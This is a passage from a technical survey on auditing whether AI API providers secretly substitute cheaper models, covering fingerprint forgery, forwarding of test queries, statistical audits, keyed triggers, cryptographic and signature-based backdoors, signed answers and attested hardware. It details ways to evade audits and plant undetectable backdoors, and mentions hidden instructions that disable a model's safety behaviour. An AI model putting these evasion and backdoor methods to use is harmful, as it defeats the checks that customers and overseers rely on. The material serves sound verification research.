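In the forgery experiment, the attacker took images from the four substitute face models and altered them until the detector accepted them. The attacker knew how AuthPrint works and had full access to the claimed model and the substitutes, but not to the secret positions or the reconstructor. It trained a stand-in detector to distinguish the claimed model's images from a substitute's, then altered each substitute image in up to 500 steps to raise the stand-in's rating of it as genuine.

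This attack succeeded every time against two detectors that don't rely on a secret, but never against AuthPrint. It needed an average of one or two steps to succeed against an ordinary classifier, and three to thirteen against a fingerprinting method published in 2019.

The drop from 100% to zero somewhat overstates the benefit of secrecy. The attacker's stand-in was a classifier, so it closely resembled the ordinary classifier under attack but did a different job from AuthPrint's reconstructor. A better-informed attacker would have guessed some pixel positions and trained its own reconstructor. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), a later version of the same paper, tests attackers who do this, and their success rate stayed at about 1% or below. However, those attacks concern a different task, in which the detector decides which of several known generators made an image. The paper's experiments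 on a provider that swaps one version of a model for a similar one include no attacker. In those experiments, a genuine image scored higher than a substitute's image 99.30% of the time.

The attacks in both versions alter finished images. A provider could instead train its cheap model on the claimed model's images, as in the language-model attacks. It wouldn't need to know the secret positions, because a close enough imitation would reproduce the pixel patterns everywhere. The StyleGAN2 results suggest that the imitation would have to be very close, but nobody appears to have tried this attack.

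The provider could also try to recover the secret by posing as a user. AuthPrint lets users submit images and get a yes or no, so the provider can change some pixels in a genuine image and see whether the verdict changes. In a worked example, Yao and Juarez calculate that the detector would reject an image once the provider had altered two of the 32 secret values. They use results from group testing, the mathematics of finding a few defective items by testing batches, to estimate that the provider would need on the order of 100,000 queries.

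They treat this estimate as a minimum, which seems too optimistic. The formula assumes that the attacker fixes every query in advance, but a real attacker can choose each query after seeing the last verdict. The guaranteed minimum is only about 445 verdicts, because a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information and picking out 32 positions among 196,608 takes about 445 bits. The practical number is higher, but it could still be far below 100,000.

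Yao and Juarez also argue that the attacker would have to discover which of about 10³⁵ possible orders the 32 positions are in. This adds little security because the error e is a sum over positions, so it is the same in any order. An attacker that knew the positions could therefore train its own reconstructor with them in any order.

They say that forgery would probably succeed if the positions or the reconstructor leaked. According to *SPRINT*, the protection drops sharply once a substantial part of the secret has leaked. That version also leaves out attackers who query the detector and learn from its results, so the most direct way of gradually uncovering the secret remains untested. Yao and Juarez recommend limiting how many images each user can submit and requiring users to identify themselves.

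### Why the verifier doesn't plant a mark

A verifier with access to the model's weights could plant a watermark before certification. Yao and Juarez advise against this because the provider would then have the same model with and without the mark. The provider could compare the two, for example by subtracting one set of weights from the other as described earlier, to find the mark or learn to forge it.

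This objection applies to a provider that built the model or had it before the verifier marked it, but not to a reseller that has received only the marked version. A fingerprint avoids the problem in both cases because there is no unmarked version to compare.

### Forwarding

A provider doesn't need to know a secret input in advance if it can recognise the input on arrival. It can use forwarding, sending anything that looks like a test to the claimed model and everything else to the counterfeit. The verifier then gets genuine answers, so no scoring rule can detect the counterfeit, even if the rule is secret. Earlier sections described several easily recognised inputs, including abstract pictures, prompts ending in random characters, and LLMmap's eight questions.

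Besides the wording of a request, a provider can look for repeated prompts, unusual settings, or a new account that sends a burst of short questions. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, advise verifiers to vary their accounts, network addresses, locations and patterns of use.

The provider can afford to be wrong quite often. The table uses the March 2026 prices quoted earlier, $5.00 and $0.05 per million input tokens.

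| Share of ordinary requests forwarded by mistake | Average cost per million input tokens | Saving compared with honest service |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.05 | 99% |
| 1% | $0.10 | 98% |
| 10% | $0.55 | 89% |
| 50% | $2.53 | 50% |

A provider that forwards suspected test queries to the genuine model keeps most of its profit even if its filter wrongly flags one ordinary request in ten, so a slightly odd test is not much better than a very odd one. The verifier needs queries that the provider cannot tell apart from its customers' requests. A provider that forwards half of its traffic will then forward only about half of the test, and the verifier can look for the counterfeit in the other half.

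### Tests made from ordinary requests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to make forwarding harder. Model Equality Testing sends the same prompt many times, which a provider could notice. The rank-based test sends each prompt once and takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

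The verifier can learn little about a model from one answer, so it generates most of the answers on its own copy of the claimed model. For each of 100 prompts, it gets one answer from the API and 100 from its copy. It then scores each answer by how predictable its words are. At every position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens.

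The verifier then finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 reference scores. If 37 of them are lower, its position is 0.37, and a random draw settles ties. If the API runs the claimed model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so the positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks words the claimed model finds unlikely will have too many positions near 1. To measure the departure from an even spread, the verifier sorts the n positions from lowest to highest and computes

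ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²,

where rᵢ is the i-th lowest position. It rejects the service if a value this large would occur less than 5% of the time with an honest provider.

Zhu and colleagues compared the test with Model Equality Testing, using 100 API queries for each. They varied the share of requests going to a quantised copy from 0% to 100% and averaged the chance of detection over that range. A test that flagged services at random 5% of the time would average 0.05.

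| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |

Neither the rank-based test nor Model Equality Testing can reliably detect 8-bit copies, which are the least likely to bother a customer. The rank-based test did better than Model Equality Testing on 4-bit copies, although its advantage for Llama is small, and it also did better when the substitute was a different model. It scored between 0.858 and 0.895 when the provider secretly added instructions meant to switch off a model's safety behaviour.

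Formatting differences affect the rank-based test less than Model Equality Testing. On one commercial service, Model Equality Testing flagged Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 18.8%. The service omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged the service in 21.1% of trials.

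The test has not been tried against a provider that knows about it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a provider could forward prompts to the genuine model when its cheap model is likely to produce unusual ranks. The experiments also cut off every answer after 30 tokens, which few customers want, so this setting might reveal the test. A verifier could avoid this by requesting full answers and scoring only the beginning, but would pay more. The verifier also needs a local copy of the model, which is harder to avoid and rules out closed models, including many of the most expensive ones.

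### One-word answers

For closed models, a verifier can make use of how bad language models are at choosing randomly. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for random numbers, letters, colours, animals, cities and other items in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times.

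The ten tasks in four languages make 40 sets of answers per model. For each set, the verifier compares the frequencies p from a trusted copy with the frequencies q from the suspected service, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2.

This is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two never give the same answer. The verifier averages it over all the sets it used and accepts the service if the average is below a threshold.

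Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where genuine models fail as often as other models pass. It was 7.3% with all 40 sets, 9.5% with 16 sets (240 queries, costing a few cents at most) and 10.6% with eight sets (about 120 queries). These rates are good enough for deciding which services to examine more closely, but not for accusing anyone. If one service in ten is dishonest, an error rate of 7.3% means that about 41% of the services that fail will be honest.

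The real error rate is probably higher, because the genuine trials compared two halves of one batch of answers from the same model. The test was less accurate when the reference came from a different provider of the same model. For 10 of 34 pairs of providers supposedly serving the same model, the answers differed by more than those of the most similar pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have been serving something else, but different software or an openly disclosed quantisation could also cause such differences.

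Bruckner considers three kinds of dishonest provider. One doesn't inspect its traffic, and the test should catch it. Another recognises published test prompts and forwards them. Bruckner answers that a request for a random colour can be worded in endless ways, which is plausible, but he leaves testing reworded prompts to future work. A provider could also filter by the type of request instead of its wording. Few paying customers ask for a random colour, and almost none ask 15 times, so the provider could forward all such requests at very little cost.

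In the remaining case, the provider trains its cheap model to give the same answers as the claimed model. Bruckner argues that this amounts to running the claimed model, since the cheap model would have to match it on every everyday question. The argument works only if the test covers every everyday question. This test covers only random and favourite choices, and a small model could probably learn to say 47 more often without learning anything else about Claude. A provider could also skip the training and draw its answers from a stored table of frequencies.

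### Estimating how much traffic the provider diverts

Two audits from 2026 use similar questions to estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* introduces IRIS, which requests short random strings of digits or bits. A classifier learns which strings the claimed model rarely produces, and the verifier counts how many of these telltale strings the service returns. If the claimed model produces them at rate a, the substitute at rate b and the service at rate f, the estimated share of diverted requests is

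(f − a) / (b − a).

Suppose a is 2%, b is 80%, and 21 of 80 answers are telltale strings. Then f is 26.25%, and the estimate is (0.2625 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 31%.

The researchers simulated dishonest services by mixing real answers from 17 commercial and open models. With 80 queries, IRIS detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. Its estimates of the diverted share were typically within about four percentage points of the true value. The detection rate covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that IRIS could tell apart well enough. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models, such as two from the Qwen3 family, which are natural choices for a provider trying to avoid notice.

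If the verifier has no data on the substitute, it doesn't know b. It can still get a lower bound on the share by setting b to 100%, and detection then falls only from 85% to 78%.

Smaller diversions take more queries to detect. In the favourable case, where the claimed model almost never produces the telltale strings, halving the diverted share roughly doubles the number of queries. Detection took about 8 queries for a diversion of 40%, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%. These figures require only that a diverted service look more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time, which is a laxer standard than a real audit would use. When the two models' answers overlap heavily, halving the diverted share quadruples the number of queries.

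*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only five multiple-choice prompts, for tasks such as picking a letter or a colour from a list. Each audit sends every prompt 50 times, or 250 requests in total, and costs an estimated $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models priced. Building the trusted reference takes 5,000 requests, but the verifier can reuse it. For those four models, which include Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time when the service ran the same model on every request, either the claimed model or one of 15 substitutes.

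They also used simulations based on stored answers to test how accurately the verifier could estimate the share of requests sent to a substitute. When that share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. With 2,500 requests, it was below 2 points for every share they report. The verifier didn't need to know which of the 15 substitutes the service was using.

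The audit's method of combining the five prompts helps if the provider recognises only some of them. Each prompt gives a p-value pⱼ, and the verifier averages tan[π(½ − pⱼ)] over the prompts. A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while a very small one adds a large amount. If the provider forwards four prompts, each with a p-value of 0.5, and the remaining prompt has a p-value of 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, so the service still clearly fails.

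Because of the same sensitivity, an honest reseller may fail the audit only because it adds instructions of its own. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed its configuration, for example by adding a neutral instruction or requesting answers in lower case. Claude passed at least 69% of the time under the mildest changes. DeepSeek passed at most 1% of the time when the added instructions were about the style or format of its answers.

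A more serious limitation is that both audits estimate the share of *test* requests that reach the substitute. If a provider forwards all of those requests to the genuine model, the estimate will be close to zero even if every customer gets the substitute. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave resellers that recognise audit requests as an open problem. Their five prompts are public, and sending each one 50 times makes them easy to spot. The IRIS stress tests include a service that knows the probes, but the paper's main figures come from services that divert requests at random. The low error rates in both papers are evidence about providers that don't look for tests.

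### Public and private probes

If the verifier publishes its test prompts, anyone can repeat the test, but the provider can prepare for it. Keeping the prompts private prevents this, but then nobody else can check the result. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend splitting the prompts into a fixed public set, which outsiders can run themselves, and a private set, which the verifier replaces over time.

Comparing results on the public and private prompts can show whether a provider prepared for the test. A provider that swaps models without preparing should fail on both sets. One that has trained its counterfeit on the public prompts, or forwards them to the genuine model, will pass on those and fail on the private ones.

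| Public set | Private set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The claimed model, or a counterfeit that can handle both sets |
| Fail | Fail | A different model or configuration, with no preparation |
| Pass | Fail | A provider that has adapted to the public prompts |
| Fail | Pass | Chance, or a harmless change that affects only the public prompts |

Passing the public set but failing the private set is stronger evidence of dishonesty than failing both, because innocent changes should affect both sets. A verifier should expect some drift even from an honest provider. Ristea and Mavroudis studied a code that OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes. OpenAI doesn't document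 exactly what the code covers, so a new code doesn't prove that the answers changed.

Comparing the provider's scores on public and private prompts is fair only if the genuine model does equally well on both sets. If the private prompts were harder, even an honest provider would score lower on them, so the verifier should first run both sets on a trusted copy. Suppose the copy passes 97% of the prompts in each set, and the provider passes 96 of 100 public prompts and 70 of 100 private ones. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly once in a million audits.

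Private prompts also become less reliable as they are reused, so the verifier has to replace them after a few uses. The new prompts must differ enough from the old ones that training on the old ones doesn't help the provider. Ristea and Mavroudis don't think these precautions can defeat a determined provider. They conclude that no probe-based test can catch a provider that has optimised its model against those probes, and that fingerprinting is better suited to detecting unintended changes.

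### Trusting a verifier nobody can check

If the test is secret, users have to trust the verifier instead of the provider. They can't see the prompts or the scoring rule, so they can't tell whether a failed audit reflects a swapped model, a badly chosen threshold or a verifier that works for a competitor. An honest provider that fails can't tell either, because it can't rerun the test to defend itself. Outsiders also can't tell whether the provider has bribed the verifier or obtained the secret.

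Yao and Juarez suggest that a regulator or a public-interest auditor could serve as the verifier. In their scheme, the verifier and the provider agree on a threshold beforehand, which gives the provider some say in how strict the test is. The verifier could also publish commitments to its private prompts, like those Adi and colleagues use for trigger sets, and reveal the prompts when it retires them. Outsiders could then confirm that the verifier hadn't changed the test after seeing the answers, and could run the old prompts on the genuine model.

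Disclosure takes more work when the scoring rule is the secret. To let others check an AuthPrint verdict, the verifier would have to reveal the pixel positions and the reconstructor, then train a new reconstructor for later tests. Retraining could take another 240 hours of processor time for a model like Stable Diffusion.

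## Tying the test to a cryptographic key

A verifier that relies on secret prompts has to keep inventing ones the provider has not already logged. A cryptographic key makes this easier because it can generate any number of test inputs, and seeing old inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Designers call several such schemes unforgeable, but sometimes they mean that other people cannot claim the owner's mark, and sometimes that other people cannot make new triggers. A check on a provider instead needs a response that only the claimed model can produce.

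### Commitments, authentication codes and signatures

All three tools can be built from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the input changes the string unpredictably, and nobody can work back from the string to the input.

The owner can commit to a trigger set without revealing it by hashing it together with a long random number and publishing the result. When the owner later reveals the trigger set and the number, anyone can repeat the hash to confirm that the trigger set is the same. If a trusted service records the date of publication, the commitment also proves that the trigger set existed by then.

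A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check a tag by recalculating it. Someone without the key cannot make a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing the tags of many other messages.

A digital signature uses two keys. The owner signs with the private key. The public key can only be used to check signatures, so the owner can give it to everyone. A message authentication code (MAC) uses the same key to make and check tags, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one.

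### What a timestamp settles

Liu and colleagues add a timestamped commitment to every ownership scheme they study. The commitment covers the accuser's identity, the accuser's model, the trigger inputs and their labels. The judge then checks that the accuser's and the suspect's models both give the expected labels, that the commitment is valid, and that it predates any commitment the suspect made.

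These checks prevent anyone from forging a claim to have registered the test by a certain date, but none of them exposes a counterfeit model trained on the genuine trigger set, because nobody disputes the owner's registration in that case.

*FIT-Print* (2025) notes that even in ownership disputes, a timestamp doesn't stop the false claims described earlier, because the accuser registers the evidence in advance.

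In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) use a hash to choose the expected answers. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The owner then hashes each question together with all ten questions and the whole list, and uses the last byte of the hash to pick the response to that question. Finally, the owner fine-tunes the model to give these responses.

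Tying the test to a key makes it harder to claim someone else's model by asking it odd questions and presenting its answers as a secret mark. The chance that all ten answers match the hash is about 1 in 10²⁴, but the check requires only two matches. A cheat who chose questions that the model naturally answers with phrases from the list would get two matches in about one attempt in 1,500. Each attempt takes little more than changing a question and repeating the hash.

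The scheme gives even less protection against a dishonest provider. Russinovich and colleagues say forgery is infeasible "without fine-tuning the model", but a provider can fine-tune its own model. The hash uses no secret key, so a provider that has the questions and the list can calculate the expected answers without querying the genuine model. Its model doesn't need to learn all ten answers. If it gives each learned answer 90% of the time, learning three is enough to pass 97% of the time.

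The experiments also suggest that small language models can learn such a mark. Four models, including Phi-3-mini, learned theirs with an average strength of at least 93.8%. Learning the mark requires memorising only ten short responses, whereas a small model might fail to memorise thousands of long ones.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) defines forgery even more narrowly, as finding a key that matches a model without changing any of its weights. This definition excludes a provider that trains the mark into another model. Checking the watermark also requires access to the weights, which an API customer doesn't have.

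### A mark that resists a second mark

Adi and colleagues found that after a second watermark is added to a marked model, further training damages it more than the original. Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and found the opposite. On three of their four tasks, the second mark kept about 82% accuracy after further training, while the original fell to about 57%. They designed null embedding to prevent anyone from adding a second mark.

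The mark is a small block of pixels, usually 6 × 6. The owner sets each pixel in the block to either 2,000 or −2,000, when ordinary pixel values lie between 0 and 1. From the start of training, the model learns two rules:

- If a picture contains the block, ignore the block and give the picture's correct label.
- If the signs of all the values in the block are reversed, give one fixed label whatever the picture shows.

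The owner chooses the block by signing a string that contains its identity and the date, then hashing the signature to get the pattern, its position and the fixed label. A trusted authority later checks the signature with the owner's public key and recomputes the same block. The model passes if it follows each rule on more than 80% of the test pictures.

The scheme strongly resists a second mark. When Li and colleagues tried to train another block into marked models, ordinary accuracy fell to between 11% and 36% across six tasks, and accuracy on the new mark reached only 5% to 28%. The model would have to unlearn one set of classification rules before it could learn another.

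This doesn't stop a provider from training the owner's mark into a fresh model, which has no earlier mark to conflict with the new one. On handwritten digits, training a model from scratch with a chosen block took about 100,000 batches of data, while adding that block to a model with a different mark took about ten times as many. Marked models reached at least 95% of the accuracy of unmarked ones with at most 15% more training time. Li and colleagues exclude this attacker because someone able to train a model from scratch has no need to steal one, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a dishonest provider.

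Null embedding might still create some extra work for the provider. Li and colleagues say that an owner can add it only during a model's initial training. If this is true of finished models without a mark, a provider couldn't download a cheap model and fine-tune the block into it. But Li and colleagues only tested adding blocks to models that already had one.

The provider could probably pass the test without any training. A block of values near ±2,000 is easy to spot, and one test picture reveals its pattern and position. A short program could paint over the block and let the cheap model classify the rest of the picture. When the block's signs are reversed, the program could return the fixed label, which the provider can learn from the genuine model. The owner's signature prevents other people from claiming the block as their own, but anyone who has seen the block can copy it or respond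 to it.

### BranchWM: a keyed trigger

Zhao and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and put the watermark in the owner's API. Their scheme, BranchWM, adds a separate piece of code called a branch. It is meant for resellers that buy access to the owner's API, and it works as follows:

1. The verifier writes an ordinary prompt and calculates its MAC with a secret key.
2. The verifier converts the MAC into text and appends it to the prompt. The result is the trigger.
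3. The branch splits each incoming request into a prompt and a possible MAC, then uses the same key to check whether they match.
4. If they match, the API returns evidence of ownership, such as "I am model B from owner A!" Otherwise it returns the model's normal answer.
5. The verifier checks the evidence. A counterfeit model has no such branch, so it returns none.

Zhao and colleagues prove that making a trigger without the key is as hard as forging a MAC. Any method for writing prompts that activate the branch without the key would also forge MACs, because each prompt would contain a valid MAC for a message that the key holder had never tagged. For the same reason, a customer's prompt will practically never activate the branch by accident, so the researchers call the scheme "performance-lossless".

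The test also gives clearer results than a statistical comparison, because an honest service should return evidence every time. In a theft case, one piece of evidence is enough to incriminate the suspect, but a verifier checking a provider should require evidence for every trigger, since a reseller may use the cheap model for only some requests.

An honest reseller may add instructions to the customer's prompt, which changes the message so that the MAC no longer matches. The branch would have to find the customer's original words and check only those.

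The proof covers the trigger but not the evidence. If the evidence is a fixed sentence, a reseller that has seen that sentence once can repeat it whenever they recognise a trigger. The basic triggers are easy to recognise because they encode the MAC as a string of unrelated words.

Zhao and colleagues therefore describe a second version that hides both the trigger and the evidence in fluent text. A language model writes the trigger by continuing the prompt one token at a time. Before each token, a hash of the previous token splits the vocabulary in half, and the next bit of the MAC determines which half the new token comes from. A 512-bit MAC takes 512 tokens this way, compared with about 33 garbled tokens in the basic version for a vocabulary of 50,000. The evidence is a similar pattern hidden in the model's answer, and only someone with the key can read it.

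A reseller might still store the evidence from one trigger and reuse it for another with a similar meaning. Zhao and colleagues suggest putting the time in the evidence, or deriving the key for the evidence from the trigger's MAC so that old evidence does not fit a new trigger. The second change would make the response depend on both the request and a secret. They argue that such a response would be hard to forge, but they don't prove it.

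The scheme uses a MAC instead of a signature mainly because a MAC is faster. The table gives the time needed to check one request. The plain hash time of 0.0114 milliseconds is a measured value, and the other times follow from the reported ratios.

| Method | Type | Time per check | Compared with plain hash | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 | Hash without a key | 0.0114 ms | 1 | 512 bits |
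| HMAC-SHA512 | MAC | 0.014 ms | 1.2 | 512 bits |
| FALCON-512 | Signature | 0.060 ms | 5.3 | 5,520 bits |
| ECDSA | Signature | 0.74 ms | 64.7 | 326 bits |

Language models often take seconds to answer, so even the slowest signature method would add a negligible delay. Zhao and colleagues' objection that signatures are too slow for real services is therefore unconvincing for these models. Length is a better objection to FALCON, since its signature would need 5,520 tokens of fluent text. The ECDSA signature, however, is shorter than the MAC.

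### Signature-based backdoors

BranchWM adapts a construction from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which warns about dishonest companies that train models for others. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a branch in the classifier and can then get any application approved by changing a few minor details.

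The construction treats each input as three parts: a message w, one bit y that selects the answer, and a block of bits σ that may contain a signature. If h is the original classifier, the new one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The holder of the private key can choose the classifier's answer by changing the bit y and the bits of σ. Someone who can only query the classifier cannot find an input on which its answer differs from the original classifier's.

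The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that working triggers do not help anyone make new ones. In the formal definition, an attacker receives the whole model and as many triggers as it asks for, then must produce a trigger it was not given. Using the old triggers to do this would mean forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with a simpler checksum-based backdoor, where someone who sees enough triggers can learn the rule.

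Signed triggers therefore avoid the weakness of shared patterns such as a visible patch.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a key-based watermark for image classifiers. They used 100 pictures of handwritten digits as triggers, signed each one, and gave each a label calculated from a secret key. A signature checker runs alongside the classifier and replaces its answer when the signature is valid. With valid signatures, the system gave the expected label for every trigger. That fell to 14% of triggers on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet when the signatures weren't valid. The classifier's ordinary accuracy didn't change, because the method doesn't retrain it.

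Signatures can add substantial overhead for small image models. In a related experiment, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra hid signatures in image pixels. Extracting one type of signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest classifier took to classify an image, and that signature was too long to fit in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Copying the branch

Non-replicability keeps others from making triggers, but a dishonest provider doesn't need to make any to pass the test. It needs only to respond correctly to the triggers it receives, and whether it can do so depends on what it has access to.

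A reseller that buys access to the owner's API has neither the model's weights nor the branch. Without the key, it can't check whether a request contains a valid MAC, and its cheap model can't produce the evidence. It can still forward every suspicious request to the owner's API, which will return genuine evidence. Zhao and colleagues accept that this defeats the test if the reseller recognises the trigger. They say a simple perplexity filter would catch the garbled triggers, and existing detectors of machine-written text would easily catch the fluent ones.

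They answer that every detector raises some false alarms, so a reseller that used one would lose many ordinary queries. This is a good argument against a thief who blocks suspicious requests, but a reseller that forwards them can tolerate many false alarms, as the cost figures in the previous section show.

A provider that runs the model on its own machines, such as a cloud company hosting it for the owner, has a stronger attack. Customers' requests go to the provider, so the branch has to run there too. The provider can copy the branch, attach it to a cheaper model and stop running the expensive one. Triggers then get the correct response from the branch, while customers get answers from the cheaper model.

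The provider can copy the branch that checks signatures even if the private key stays secret, because the branch needs only the public key to recognise a valid signature. If the expected labels come from another secret, as in the watermark by Ngo and colleagues, the branch must contain either that secret or a list of the labels, and the provider copies that too. A MAC is worse for the owner because the branch then contains the secret key, which lets the provider make its own triggers.

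Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier's weights, because none of the steps for signing, checking or replacing the answer involves the classifier. They present this as a strength, but the same reasoning applies when the provider replaces the whole classifier, which is why the copy works. Their security guarantees assume that the adversary can only query the system, which isn't true of a company that hosts it.

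A provider that holds the code can counterfeit this kind of watermark more easily than a trained backdoor. The provider doesn't have to train anything, the cheap model loses no accuracy, and every trigger gets the right response. The non-replicability proof remains correct because the provider forges no signatures.

The owner might try to make the branch impossible to separate from the model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but its internal details stay hidden. Its signature scheme relies on a secret key inside the network, which anyone inspecting the network could read if it weren't obfuscated. If an owner could obfuscate a model and its branch as a single program, a host couldn't cut out the branch. But the host could still run the whole program for suspicious requests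 and a cheap model for the rest, which would put it in much the same position as a reseller.

### Signing every answer

An owner can also sign the answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add signatures to existing language-model APIs. The customer includes a fresh random number with the request. The owner's API hashes the request together with this number, hashes the complete answer, signs the two hashes and attaches the signature to the answer. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the owner's public key. If a reseller has changed the request or the answer, the check fails.

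Many APIs send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces in a chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i, pieceᵢ)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The starting value c₀ comes from the request. Removing, changing or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the owner has signed.

Signed answers prevent a reseller from cheating by forwarding only test requests to the owner. The customer can check every answer, so there are no separate test requests for the reseller to pick out. The reseller can get valid signatures only by sending every request to the owner, which is the service it promised.

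The signature has to cover the name of the model. Otherwise a reseller could send the request to a cheaper model from the same owner and pass on a correctly signed answer. AEX lets the customer choose which parts of the request the signature covers, because honest intermediaries sometimes add routing information. A customer worried about substitution must include the model name. The customer can also mark the signature as required, so that a service that can't provide one has to return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

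Signing adds very little delay. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a similar system on a widely used open-source relay. The model's server signs the parts of an answer that a software agent will act on, such as commands, and a small program on the user's computer checks them. The system rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. Detecting model substitution would require the server to sign the whole answer, because an ordinary chat reply contains no commands.

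The main obstacle is that model owners have to take part. Luo and colleagues report that providers don't currently attach signatures that customers can use to check where an answer came from. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a similar signature for Claude. The API returns the model's reasoning in an encrypted signature field, and when a customer sends it back, the API uses the field to verify that Claude produced the reasoning. A customer might be able to test a reseller by sending a field the reseller supplied to the official API. The documentation doesn't state whether the field is tied to a particular question or Claude model, so a reseller might pass the test by reusing an old field or by using a cheaper Claude model.

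A signature can also be embedded in the text itself. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) generate candidate passages and keep those that encode the next part of a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Short answers have little room for a signature, and a practical version must also survive editing. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable watermarks exist in principle but remain impractical with current embedding methods.

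Even an unforgeable text watermark may not prove that the model answered the customer's question. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines a forgery as a text that passes the check but contains no long passage close to any genuine answer the attacker has seen. A reseller can therefore return an old answer, or surround a genuine passage with text from a cheap model, without committing forgery. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2024) addresses the reuse of old answers by embedding a hash of the prompt in the answer. AEX addresses both problems because its signature covers the request and the complete answer.

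These signatures are useful only if the signer is honest. Zhang and colleagues say an API sold under a model's name should preserve the link between that name and the system that answers. AEX links a request to an answer, but Guan states that it doesn't prove which weights produced the answer. The link between request and answer is enough to catch a dishonest reseller if the customer trusts the owner. It doesn't help if the owner secretly swaps its own model, or if the suspect is a hosting company with the signing key on its machines, because either could sign a cheap model's answers.

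The response therefore has to depend on a secret key that the provider can't extract and can use only for answers that the claimed model has computed. Keeping the key in secure hardware is one way to attempt this.

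## Proving which model ran with secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs

The checks described so far infer a model's identity from its answers. A provider can pass them by training another model to give the right answers or by getting those answers from the genuine model. To prove which model it ran, a provider can commit to a set of weights, then supply evidence that those weights produced the text the customer received. This evidence can come from a chip that reports what software it is running or from a mathematical proof of the computation. Because the evidence depends on the weights, training a cheaper model to imitate the claimed one no longer helps.

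### How attested hardware identifies a model

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes current servers in which Intel's processors encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine and Nvidia's GPUs extend the protection to the model and data they process. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed report on the software that the virtual machine loaded when it started. The signature traces back to the chip maker's key.

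Cai and colleagues built a language-model API this way:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system, the startup files and the startup command. The result is called the measurement.
2. A program among the startup files checks the disk, which holds the inference software. Removing this program would change the measurement.
3. The inference software hashes the model's weights and checks that the hash is the one recorded for that model's name.
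4. The software generates a pair of keys inside the protected machine, and the private key stays there.
5. The processor signs a report that ties the public key to the measurement.
6. The user checks the chip maker's signature, compares the measurement with a published value, and confirms that the connection to the API uses the key from the report.

The key links the report to the answer because only the attested software can decrypt the user's requests and encrypt the replies. Without the key, a provider could show everyone a valid report from one genuine protected machine and answer customers from a different, cheaper machine.

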